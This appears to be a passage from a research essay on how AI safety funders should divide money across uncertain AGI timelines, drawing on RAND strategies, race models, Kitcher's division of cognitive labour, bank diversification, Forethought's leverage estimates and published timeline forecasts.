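Governments can also spend money to preserve their options. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND in April, proposes a way for the United States to do this. Frelinger and Mueller worry that countries will race for AGI because they expect the first to reach it to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. An all-out race would itself seriously endanger American security.

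The plan is mainly for the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways to counter adversaries' military uses of AI. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave later leaders with as many options as possible.

Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Missile submarines are the standard example. They are expensive, but a country whose submarines can survive a surprise attack doesn't have to launch its missiles at the first warning, so its leaders have time to find out what is really happening.

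The AGI Rideout strategy does not try to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down, which makes it easier for people who disagree about timelines to support but also limits what it can do. If the first country to build AGI could quickly disarm all the others, resilience might not preserve options for long. And if the main danger is an AI system that its own developers can't control, countering foreign armies addresses only part of the problem.

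RAND has since published a broader plan, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises. It is called "Freedom of Action" and describes seven possible strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a verified global moratorium and faster development. The best choice among them depends on five open questions:

- How close is AI to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits?
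- Can people and advanced AI coexist?
- Can countries agree to hold back?
- Can one country gain a decisive lead?
- Can a government stop a rival's AI programme?

RAND advises investing now so that the United States can still choose later. One proposed investment is technology for checking that countries keep to an agreement. A verified moratorium will be possible only if that technology exists before leaders want it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that the country would have to spend a lot of money even if its main goal were to keep its options open.

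### Waiting as a bet on late AI

Holding money back usually means taking a side on timelines. With *h* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.9, a foundation that waits gets 30% of the best possible result if the transformation is early and 90% if it is late. Its regret is 70 units in the first case and 6 in the second. Someone confident that AI will transform the world by 2030 would see little difference between this policy and Programme B.

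The foundation can answer the objection by funding the urgent work now and holding only the money meant for the slower work. Waiting cuts A's value by 70% but B's by only 10%, so B's budget is the better one to hold. If the foundation puts about $19 million into A today and holds the other $81 million, it gets about 43.5 units whether the transformation comes early or late. Splitting all the money between A and B today guarantees at most 37.5 units. To minimise its largest regret, the foundation would instead put about $52 million into A and hold the rest.

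This works only if B can wait. If B would lose half of its value during a delay of several years, *r* is 0.5 and *h* + *r* is only 0.8, so the foundation should fund both programmes now. The argument for waiting is therefore weakest for field-building projects, which need time to grow and which people who expect late AI tend to favour.

An organisation can sometimes keep more options open by spending early than by saving, because some options exist only for those who have already committed. A laboratory can't train a large model at short notice if it hasn't reserved the computers, and governments are unlikely to take emergency advice from a group they have never heard of. Meta's early data centres also preserve options, because the computers have other uses.

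Competition makes waiting even less attractive. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) studies pairs of firms that would each like to wait for better information but fear that the other will invest first. When both rush, they lose value they could have had by waiting. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) finds that rivals who can respond to each other's investments may drive the value of waiting to zero, although they can also settle into behaviour that preserves some of it.

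Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race to AGI is worse, because even the danger of a catastrophe won't make the competitors wait. Suppose two laboratories could each release a system with a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs both of them 1,000 units. If the system is safe, the laboratory that released it gains 100 and the other gains nothing. A laboratory that expects its rival to go ahead anyway faces these choices:

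| | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Release first | 20% | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120 |
| Wait while the rival releases | 20% | −0.2 × 1,000 = −200 |

Releasing first is better by 80 units, though both laboratories would prefer that nobody released anything. If the disaster caused a loss of 10,000 units instead, both payoffs would be far lower, but the gap would still be 80 because each laboratory suffers the loss either way.

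The result depends on the rival going ahead whatever the first laboratory does. If the rival would wait when the first laboratory waited, both would get zero, which is better than −120. Tan discusses earlier work by Helen Weeds in which enough uncertainty leads both competitors to hold back. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which countries can sustain cooperation if they fear misaligned AI more than they value being first. Tan replies that this model describes the time before a race begins, and that once a race is under way each side should expect the other to accelerate. Tan proposes changing the payoffs by making developers liable for harm or by sharing the winner's gains.

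The foundation is not in this kind of race. If another funder pays for Programme A first, the world still benefits, and the foundation can spend its money on something else. A company that sells AI may have to commit early to avoid losing its market, but a grant-maker can base its decision on how much delay would harm the work itself.

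## Specialise as organisations, diversify as a field

An early programme and a late programme do the same good whether one foundation funds both or two foundations fund one each. An organisation that cares only about the result therefore doesn't need to balance its own projects. On this view, the field as a whole should diversify. Each organisation should ask what the field's portfolio lacks, and can then put all its resources into supplying that.

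### Ten funders with one forecast

Suppose that instead of a single foundation there are ten funders with $10 million each. Each has a small staff and can manage only one programme. The payoff from each programme follows the square-root curve used earlier, but now depends on the field's total spending on that programme. All ten funders put the probability of an early transformation at 0.4.

If a funder ignores the other nine, its $10 million seems to add 12.6 expected units in Programme A and 11.4 in Programme B. All ten funders make the same calculation and choose A.

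| Funders backing A | Funders backing B | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| 9 | 1 | 94.9 | 19.0 | 49.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 89.4 | 26.8 | 51.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 77.5 | 37.9 | 53.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 70.7 | 42.4 | 53.7 |

With five or six funders in A and the rest in B, the field gets about 53.7 units instead of 40, even though each funder still backs only one of the two. Most of the gain comes from the first funder to move from A to B, which adds 11.4 units in B and loses only 2.1 in A.

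The funders could reach this split without any central plan. If they gave one at a time and looked at what the others had already funded, they would alternate between A and B until the last funder, who would find the two almost exactly equal. They could also reach it by disagreeing. If five of them put the probability at 0.2 and five at 0.6, the first five would back B and the other five A. If they all adopted the average forecast of 0.4, they would all back A again, unless they also started taking one another's grants into account.

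The field would do just as well if each funder put 55% of its money into A and could run both programmes at no extra cost. The example therefore doesn't prove that organisations should specialise. The case for specialising depends on what an organisation loses by doing several things at once. Good Ventures, for instance, found that it had spread its leaders' time too thin. If running two programmes wasted a tenth of every funder's money, the field would get 51.1 units. With proportional payoffs, as before, all ten funders would be right to choose A.

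### When one success is enough

The other main argument for a diverse field is that its projects are less likely to all fail for the same reason. Suppose the field runs ten research projects, each with a 10% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being true, and all succeed if it is true, the chance of at least one success is only 10%.

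The expected number of successes is one in both cases, so the correlation makes no difference if every success is worth the same to the field. It matters when the first success is worth much more than the rest, as when any one of ten methods would make an AI system safe, or when failing at everything is especially bad, perhaps because the funders would then give up on the field.

A shared assumption can even help when one plan needs all ten projects to succeed. The plan has a 10% chance of success if the projects succeed or fail together, but only a one-in-ten-billion chance if they are independent.

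Most real projects lie between the extremes. Suppose the shared assumption has an even chance of being true, and each project has an independent 20% chance of success if it is true and no chance if it is false. Each project still succeeds 10% of the time overall, and the chance of at least one success is 45%.

An organisation looking for a gap should therefore compare projects by how much they add to the field's chance of success. Suppose one success is enough, and all ten existing projects will succeed if a shared assumption is true, which has a 10% chance, and fail otherwise. An eleventh project that relies on the same assumption adds nothing. An independent project with a 5% chance is half as likely to succeed, but it raises the field's chance from 10% to 14.5%.

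### Why credit can spread researchers out

Philosophers of science call this problem the *division of cognitive labour*. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) introduces it with a story about chemistry in 1787. The evidence favours the old theory, that burning releases phlogiston, by 51 to 49. Then Antoine Lavoisier does an experiment that puts his rival theory ahead by the same margin. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, the whole profession switches as soon as the news spreads. Anyone directing research for the community's benefit would want people working on both theories while the evidence is so close.

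Kitcher thinks a stubborn minority can be useful even when the evidence is less balanced. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Du Toit may have been unreasonable to persist, but geology benefited from having someone work on the theory.

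In Kitcher's main model, chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. The chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is its chance with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed.

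Suppose there are 20 chemists, with invented values of 60% for crystallography, 30% for model-building and 0.3 for *k*. Everyone agrees that crystallography is the better method, so if each chemist chooses the better method, all 20 choose crystallography.

| How the chemists choose | Crystallography | Model-building | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks the better method | 20 | 0 | 60% |
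| Each wants the prize | 14 | 6 | 84% |
| Best for the community | 11 | 9 | 86% |

In the middle row, the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. If all 20 work on crystallography, each has a 3% chance of the prize, but a chemist who leaves to build models alone has nearly 8%. Chemists keep leaving until nobody would gain by switching, and the ambitious community ends up close to the best division without anyone intending it.

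The same thing would happen with the ten funders. Suppose each wants to maximise its expected share of the credit, and funders of the same programme share its credit equally. They settle at six in A and four in B, which is the best split, though the match is exact only because of the square-root curve. Earlier, donors' concern for their own contributions led to collective defeat because they wanted to avoid the risk of achieving nothing. Here the funders want credit but don't mind that risk, and the field benefits.

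Credit works less well when a method needs several people before it achieves much. Suppose, following another of Kitcher's curves, that model-building needs six chemists to reach its full potential and the first few make slow progress. A lone model-builder has a 2.2% chance of the prize, less than the 3% from staying in crystallography, so nobody leaves, even though two who left together would each have a 3.9% chance. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. In AI safety, a foundation that can pay for a new team could do the same. Small grants to isolated researchers might leave a neglected approach looking hopeless only because too few people had worked on it.

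Prize-seekers also need to know roughly how promising each method is and how many people are using it. Kitcher defends this assumption as an idealised version of the ordinary sense that too many or too few people are working on something. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* examines the assumptions behind Kitcher's model and a related one by Michael Strevens. Timing is one reason to doubt these assumptions. If all ten funders learn on the same day that A is crowded and all move to B, the field gets 36 units, even fewer than the 40 it started with.

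### Banks that diversify in the same way

When every organisation diversifies, the whole industry can become more fragile. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, shows that diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but many banks more likely to fail together.

For example, suppose there are two unrelated assets, each equally likely to return any value from 0% to 100%. A bank fails if it earns less than 10%.

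| What the two banks hold | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that exactly one fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| Half of each asset | 2% | 0% | 2% |

If the assets return 4% and 14%, two banks that split their money evenly between them both earn 9% and both fail. If each bank had held a different asset, the one with the better asset would have survived.

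Diversifying still cuts the average number of failures in this example from 0.2 to 0.04. Specialised banks are better for the economy only if losing both banks does more than 18 times as much damage as losing one. That may be true if, when only one bank fails, the other can keep lending or take over its customers. Wagner finds that when joint failures do enough damage, the best amount of diversification can be very small.

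In 2011 Nicholas Beale and colleagues found the same tension in models of banking systems and suggested that regulators encourage banks to diversify differently from one another. Banks are unlikely to do this unprompted. Wagner (2009) points out in *Efficient Asset Allocations in the Banking Sector and Financial Regulation* that a bank's choice of assets determines whether its crises come when other banks are also weak, and that those other banks bear part of the cost. Some evidence also comes from real banks. Naohisa Hirakata, Yosuke Kido and Jie Liang Thum studied regional banks in Japan, each too small to threaten the financial system alone, and concluded that together they could be "systemic as a herd", according to Central Banking's *Individual bank diversification can increase systemic risk, researchers find*.

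The result applies only partly to funders. A grant does the same good whoever pays for it, so ten funders with identical portfolios can still add up to a well-balanced field. The result applies more closely when funders could all run out of money together, or when they all rely on the same analysis. *A simulation of the insurance industry* examines the second problem among insurers that use the same risk models.

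Suppose all ten funders can now split their money, and each chooses the best split for a forecast of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.2. The field gets 36 expected units out of a possible 52. If half the funders had used a forecast of 0.2, the field would have got 48. A second forecasting team with different methods could therefore be worth paying for even if it is no better than the first.

### A portfolio for AI safety

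An early proposal for AI safety came from Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. Nobody knew how advanced AI systems would be designed, so Krakovna wanted different teams to work from different assumptions, in the hope that at least some would be right. The proposal compares assumptions on questions such as these:

- How similar will future AI systems be to present ones?
- Should people specify directly what a system must do or avoid, or should it learn this from human feedback?
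- Will an advanced system be a single agent or many separately trained parts?

Krakovna then looked for reasonable assumptions that few people were exploring, such as systems built from separate parts and less popular learning algorithms. By this standard, a project is worthwhile if it helps cover the space of reasonable assumptions. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, did controversial theoretical research, but Krakovna considered it quite useful to the field because it combined assumptions that no other group was exploring.

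The particular gaps date from before large language models, but the method doesn't depend on those gaps. Its weakness is that it gives little guidance on how likely an assumption must be to count as reasonable. If ten projects rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being true, an independent project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success also covers new ground, but it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the field's chances.

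Krakovna also mentioned the idea of choosing grants by lottery from the proposals that pass a quality check. This would stop reviewers with similar tastes from picking similar projects. The grants can only be as diverse as the applications, though, so a funder might also have to look for people with unusual approaches.

The current version of the proposal is mostly about timing. In his essay for Forethought, Ord says the ideal portfolio should include several things that help if the transformation comes late. He thinks people working on AI's risks probably undervalue projects that take five years or more. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses it is still their best option about half the time once they allow for AI arriving first.

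Ord developed the advice in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, in which he favours "specialisation across a portfolio". Governments and the AI safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeframe, but individuals needn't each hedge across all of them. People who can achieve something now should keep at it. Those with a rare chance to build an institution, or to spend a decade rising to a position of influence, shouldn't abandon it because AI might come first. A five-year project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative is still the better choice even if that risk halves its expected value.

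Specialising means accepting that your own work may turn out to be useless. In the two-programme example, a funder who backs only B has a 40% chance of achieving nothing. Ord thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel in that case, and he lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact as a common mistake in planning for AI.

In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly concludes that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a new graduate and a senior government official can achieve very different things in the next few years.

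An organisation's own strengths should count for less when the field is more unbalanced. With six funders in A and four in B, another $10 million adds 2.5 units if spent on A and 2.7 if spent on B, so a new funder who is 10% better than others at running A should choose A. If all ten funders are in A, the same money adds 2.0 units there and 11.4 in B. A new funder would then have to be nearly six times as good as others at running A to justify choosing it.

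### Other people's plans

All of this requires knowing what everyone else is doing, which Ord admits is hard. Published grants show what funders chose in the past, but a new organisation needs to know what they will support in two years. Funders could help by sharing their plans with one another before committing money, and by saying which projects they rejected only for lack of money or staff time.

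It is also unclear whose work belongs in the portfolio. Ord thinks governments and most of the world do too little to prepare for an early transformation, while the people most concerned about AI may do too little to prepare for a late one. An organisation deciding what is missing could therefore reach opposite answers depending on which group it looks at. The wider group seems the right one if government work could replace the organisation's own. A ministry's plan for AI accidents could replace some of a charity's planning, but not research on how to align an AI system.

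Other funders may also respond to a grant by withdrawing. Suppose $60 million is going to A and $40 million to B, and a new funder adds $10 million to B. If nobody reacts, the field gains 2.7 units. If an existing funder then moves $10 million from B to A, the field still gains 2.5 units, because that funder wants the same results and has found another good use for the money. But if the existing funder spends the $10 million outside the field instead, the field gains nothing. Funders may also delay supporting a project in the hope that another will pay. They can avoid this by agreeing in advance that each will cover a fixed share of the cost if the others do.

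Agreements are much harder between rivals. An AI company that took up a neglected approach for the sake of the industry could go bankrupt while the industry succeeded. Its investors may also own shares in the winner, but its staff probably don't. Kitcher's prize-seekers divide the work without sharing a goal, but the community benefits because it learns the structure of the molecule whoever finds it. If the winner can keep the result secret or use it against the others, a rival's project is not a hedge. Two governments that each fear the other's AI programme will therefore want to cover every promising approach themselves, and may duplicate each other's work. They can still divide research whose results both would publish, such as methods for testing whether a system is safe.

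## What extra money achieves in each future

The calculations so far have taken the two programmes' full payoffs, 100 units for A and 60 for B, as given. A real foundation would have to estimate them from how much a given amount of progress is worth in each future and how much progress its last dollar buys there. People who work on AI safety disagree about both, and they base most of their estimates on judgement rather than measurement.

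### Which future rewards effort most

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI systems take over all of AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, it estimates *leverage*, the impact an organisation can expect to have if that scenario happens, without considering how likely it is to happen.

Forethought separates two kinds of work. The first prevents AI systems from taking over, and its value is the reduction in the chance of a takeover multiplied by how good the future would be without one. The second improves the future in other ways, such as by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power, and its value is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens. Each kind of work is therefore worth more in a world where the other goal is likely to be met.

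To compare how good the future would be, two Forethought researchers each estimated four probabilities for each scenario and multiplied them. These were the chances that:

- fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything;
- the world avoids other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics;
- enough people with good values hold power;
- those people don't go wrong in working out what they value or in striking deals with others.

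On the resulting scale, 0 is a future after an AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable future.

| Value of the future in each scenario | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Second researcher | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one on the first set of estimates, and 54% more on the second. Forethought rounds this to 30–50%. The 2027 scenario scores lower mainly because very fast progress makes extreme concentration of power more likely. The 2045 scenario scores lower mainly because China is more likely to lead by then, and both researchers expect power to be more concentrated if it does.

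The two researchers' estimates of how good the future will be differ almost fivefold, but only the ratios between scenarios affect where to put effort. Those ratios are uncertain too. The first researcher's published probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which would cut the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%. The researcher also calls most of the inputs "illegible guesses". Forethought adds that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first.

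Forethought's advice depends on what someone has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who want to prevent a takeover, and can start at once, should probably focus on short timelines. They can plausibly reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more there, which makes up for the future being less valuable. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well on short timelines, because there would be too few people to hire and too little time to train more. Slower progress might also give funders time to pay for large numbers of AIs to do research while people can still control them. For work that improves the future in other ways, Forethought tentatively favours timelines of around 20 years, because it thinks a takeover is less likely the longer the world has to prepare.

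### What this does to the two programmes

If the foundation's 100 and 60 measure only how much each programme reduces the risk of a takeover, the foundation should multiply B's payoff by how many times more valuable the future is if the transformation is late rather than early. If the numbers already include this difference, multiplying would count it twice. The table treats Forethought's 2027 scenario as the early world. The last two rows assume that a late transformation is equally likely to follow the 2035 or the 2045 scenario.

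| Value of the late future | A's payoff | B's payoff | A is better above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the early one | 100 | 60 | 0.375 |
| 2035, first researcher | 100 | 77 | 0.44 |
| 2035, second researcher | 100 | 92 | 0.48 |
| 2035 or 2045, first researcher | 100 | 59 | 0.37 |
| 2035 or 2045, second researcher | 100 | 76 | 0.43 |

At the working figure of 0.4, the 2035 weights change the choice from A to B. A foundation that also allows for 2045 would fund A using the first researcher's numbers and B using the second's, although the researchers are colleagues and agree on most of the reasoning.

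### Neglect, predictability and urgency

The oldest argument for focusing on short timelines is that extra work has diminishing returns, and risks that come later will probably have had more people working on them. Cotton-Barratt (2015) made this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, concluding that, other things being equal, we should prefer to work on risks that might come early.

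Forethought's estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year suggests how large this effect could be. *Are short AI timelines really higher-leverage?*, a copy of the note with fuller footnotes, bases this range on growth in members from 2015 to 2020 and in committed money, excluding FTX's, up to 2021. Eight more years at those rates would multiply the field's resources by between 2.1 and 6. If returns follow the square-root curve used earlier, a dollar would then achieve between 1.5 and 2.4 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one. Combined with the 29–54% difference in value, this puts the threshold for funding A between 0.24 and 0.39. Neglect would then usually outweigh the better future, but this result depends on the square-root curve, which is an assumption.

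The growth rates are also out of date. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety are on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. At 25% a year, that growth would take eight years. The early world is therefore becoming less neglected too, at least in funding.

The near future is also easier to predict, which favours work aimed at short timelines. A plan for 2028 can assume roughly the same companies, technology and politicians as today, which a plan for 2035 can't. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote. A reader replying to Ord's *Broad Timelines* adds that work aimed at short timelines tends to remain useful if AI comes later, whereas work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. This seems plausible, since researchers hired for an urgent project can move to another one, but it is an impression that could be tested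 by checking how much of safety researchers' work for earlier deadlines is still in use.

The same reader thinks that short timelines offer more leverage because they are riskier, but more risk means more leverage only up to a point. If the chance of a takeover is 50% in the early world and 10% in the late one, the early world has much more risk to remove. But if a takeover is nearly certain in the early world and uncertain in the late one, effort probably achieves more in the late one. People who agree that short timelines are more dangerous can therefore disagree about where to work, depending on how dangerous they think AI is overall.

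Urgency favours the early programme only if work for a late transformation can be delayed, and slow projects often can't be. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It had more than 10,000 members 17 years later, and he thinks it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. This is a single success chosen by its founder, so it isn't evidence of how often slow projects grow this much.

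### What the largest funder says about its last dollar

Whichever future the foundation favours, it also needs to know how quickly returns fall as it spends more. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives one of the few published estimates. Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend to outside donors AI safety grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal grants of Good Ventures, its main funder.

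Several of the reasons Coefficient Giving gives for this are about who the money comes from, so it doesn't necessarily show that Good Ventures had run into steeply diminishing returns. Good Ventures chooses not to fund some promising projects, including some conservative policy groups. A group working on European policy benefits from having European donors. Many grantees also want no single source to provide most of their budget, so a dollar from someone else lets them accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

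Suppose such a grantee uses money 1.5 times as well as Good Ventures' marginal grant. An outside dollar adds 1.5 units and lets Good Ventures move a dollar from a use worth 1 unit to one worth 1.5, for a total gain of 2. An outside donor can reach the bottom of the two-to-five range through a grantee that is 50% better than the margin. The range is still a judgement from an organisation that was recruiting donors at the time. The article doesn't show how it was calculated, and the estimate is more than a year old. Spending has since risen sharply.

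On the square-root curve, an increase from $351 million to $1 billion a year would make the last dollar about 59% as productive as before. But Coefficient Giving reports that it keeps finding many opportunities it is excited about. Both could be true, because the curve may have moved. Better AI models have given safety researchers new tools, and more qualified people want to work in the field. So comparing one year's grants with the next can't show how steeply returns diminish within a year.

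### More money than people to spend it

In 2024 money was short. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, by Benjamin Todd, listed ways to spend another $10 million, such as extra places on fellowship programmes, though he thought returns there were probably diminishing. By May 2026 the complaint was a shortage of grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

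A commenter who had helped choose grants for another funder found this puzzling, and named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It wants funding from other sources.
- It could use the money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- Its need is recent, and Coefficient Giving can't keep reassessing every grantee.
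- It is waiting for staff to review it.

Only the second reason is a sign of diminishing returns. The first means that the funder is the wrong one for the organisation, and the last two mean that the funder is short of staff. A count of unfunded organisations is therefore little help in estimating the value of another dollar unless one knows why each went unfunded.

Founders are also scarce. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a post from late 2025 about Coefficient Giving's search, says that most activities that would help have no significant project devoted to them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Examples include technology for verifying AI treaties and better systems for reporting AI accidents. The first dollar in such an area could be very valuable, but a funder can't spend it until someone agrees to run the project.

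A shortage of people can make it better for even a risk-neutral foundation to split its money. Suppose Programme A can hire only enough staff to use $30 million before 2030, and anything beyond that is wasted. At a probability of 0.4, giving A $30 million and B $70 million yields 37.2 expected units, compared with 36 from giving everything to B and 12 from giving everything to A. A gets $30 million at any probability above 0.375 and nothing below it. The dispute about timelines therefore affects at most $30 million of the $100 million.

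Such limits can change. EA Funds, which launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, argues that early money creates the organisations that later donors will need. If so, money spent now also raises the return on money spent in two years, which a single-year curve doesn't show. Funders can also pay for higher salaries, which Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer. Higher salaries may attract people from AI companies, but if they would have come anyway, the extra pay buys no more research.

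### Unfunded applications and minimum sizes

According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the platform grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for an open $1 million round and funded 33 of them, with an average grant of about $30,000. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Funding those 58 at the average grant size would have taken about $1.8 million more, so the round could have nearly tripled before running out of endorsed projects. Nobody has yet measured what the funded projects or the endorsed but unfunded ones achieved.

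A larger funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended $63.1 million in its main 2026 round, more than twice the top of its own estimate. Jaan Tallinn supplied $34.1 million, almost the same as the fund's total for 2025, and Dustin Moskovitz, who joined as a funder that year, supplied the other $29.0 million. The increase shows that evaluators could find uses for a second donor's money, but not that those uses were as good as the ones they found for the first donor's.

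Returns can increase at the level of single projects. EA Funds says a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, an older post about the Transformative AI Fund's predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, called $1 million "arguably a minimum viable scale" for a fund of its kind. That amount paid for about ten person-years of work.

Some research may need far more money. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that alignment research needs a critical mass of excellent researchers working closely together, with plenty of computing power, to keep up with the AI companies. Of the grant, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. This condition suggests that Coefficient Giving sees a risk of giving a new organisation more than it can use. No one has yet tested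 whether one large group achieves more in alignment research than several small ones.

How much these minimums matter depends on their size relative to the funder's budget. A foundation with $100 million has no reason to concentrate because of a $25,000 threshold, since it could fund hundreds of pilots in each programme. But if Programme A had to be another Resolution, the base grant alone would cost more than the foundation has.

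### Forty venture deals

Returns also depend on the funder's goal. Suppose a funder backs start-ups that each have an independent 4% chance of becoming a huge success. If the funder wants as many successes as possible, returns are constant, because each start-up adds 0.04 to the expected number, which reaches 1.6 with 40 start-ups. If the funder needs only one success, returns diminish. The first 20 start-ups raise the chance of at least one success by 56 percentage points, and the next 20 raise it by only 25.

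*Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) simulated portfolios of 40 deals whose results were linked by shared shocks to their industries, regions and types of founder. One portfolio held only AI companies in California run by repeat founders. Another also backed only repeat founders but spread the deals over three industries and two states. A third resembled the industry average.

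| Portfolio | Chance of no big success | Average number of big successes, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 28.6% | 2.58 |
| Selective but diversified | 28.0% | 2.57 |
| Industry average | 37.0% | 2.14 |

Diversifying the selective portfolio reduced the chance of failure by 0.6 percentage points, whereas either selective portfolio differed from the industry average by about 9 points. In a separate test with identical deals, doubling each deal's chance of success from 4% to 8% cut the chance of having no big success from 33.4% to 14.0%. On these figures, an investor who can pick better deals gains much more from picking them than from diversifying.

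However, these results come from a simulation, not records of real funds. Sakamoto and colleagues assigned the chances of success and gave repeat founders better odds, so the results aren't evidence that choosing such founders works. They used public share prices from 2020 to 2025 to estimate how industries move together, and took the average correlation between companies, 0.12, from models of bank loans. The diversified portfolio also stayed within AI, financial technology and business software, which tend to rise and fall together. When all deals were identical and the only shocks were to industries, spreading a portfolio from one industry to five lowered the chance of no big success from 32.4% to 29.2%. Diversifying a grant portfolio could help more or less than this, depending on how closely its projects are linked.

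### What data would settle it

Funders could measure the slope of returns by following applicants on both sides of their cut-off. They could start with the 33 projects that grantmaking.ai funded and the endorsed ones that it didn't. If reviewers can't rank the endorsed applicants with confidence, a lottery among them would give a fairer comparison. Funders could also test whether projects need a minimum amount of money by giving some applicants everything they asked for and others half.

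Some large grants already provide natural tests of what extra money achieves. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. It has also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. If outside experts graded work from before and after each organisation grew, without knowing when it was done, funders could see whether output had kept pace with spending.

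Such studies need better public records. *We're building grantmaking.ai* points out that outsiders can't tell whether a project already has all the money it needs or will close without another $30,000. A shared register of what each project asked for, what it received and why any funders turned it down would help distinguish a lack of good projects from a lack of staff to assess them.

No study can measure how good the future will be after a transformation in 2027 or 2045, so Forethought's weights will remain judgements, but the foundation can check whether they affect its choice. At a probability of 0.5, A has the higher expected value under every weight calculated above, so staff who accept that probability don't need to agree on the weights, whereas at 0.4 the choice depends on which weights they use.

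## Whether forecasts of AI can guide the choice in time

The foundation's working estimate of the probability that AI transforms the world by the end of 2030 is 0.4, with a credible range of 0.2 to 0.6. It can check the estimate and the range against published forecasts. It then has to judge how far to trust those forecasts and whether better ones will arrive while it can still use them.

### What forecasters expect

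In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

Ord compares this with a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo made for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He considered 2028 the most likely single year, yet gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. People often confuse the most likely year with the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story about superhuman AI in *AI 2027*, and later had to add a note that 2027 was their most likely year and their medians were somewhat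 later.

Larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May. The survey asked about a commercial AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

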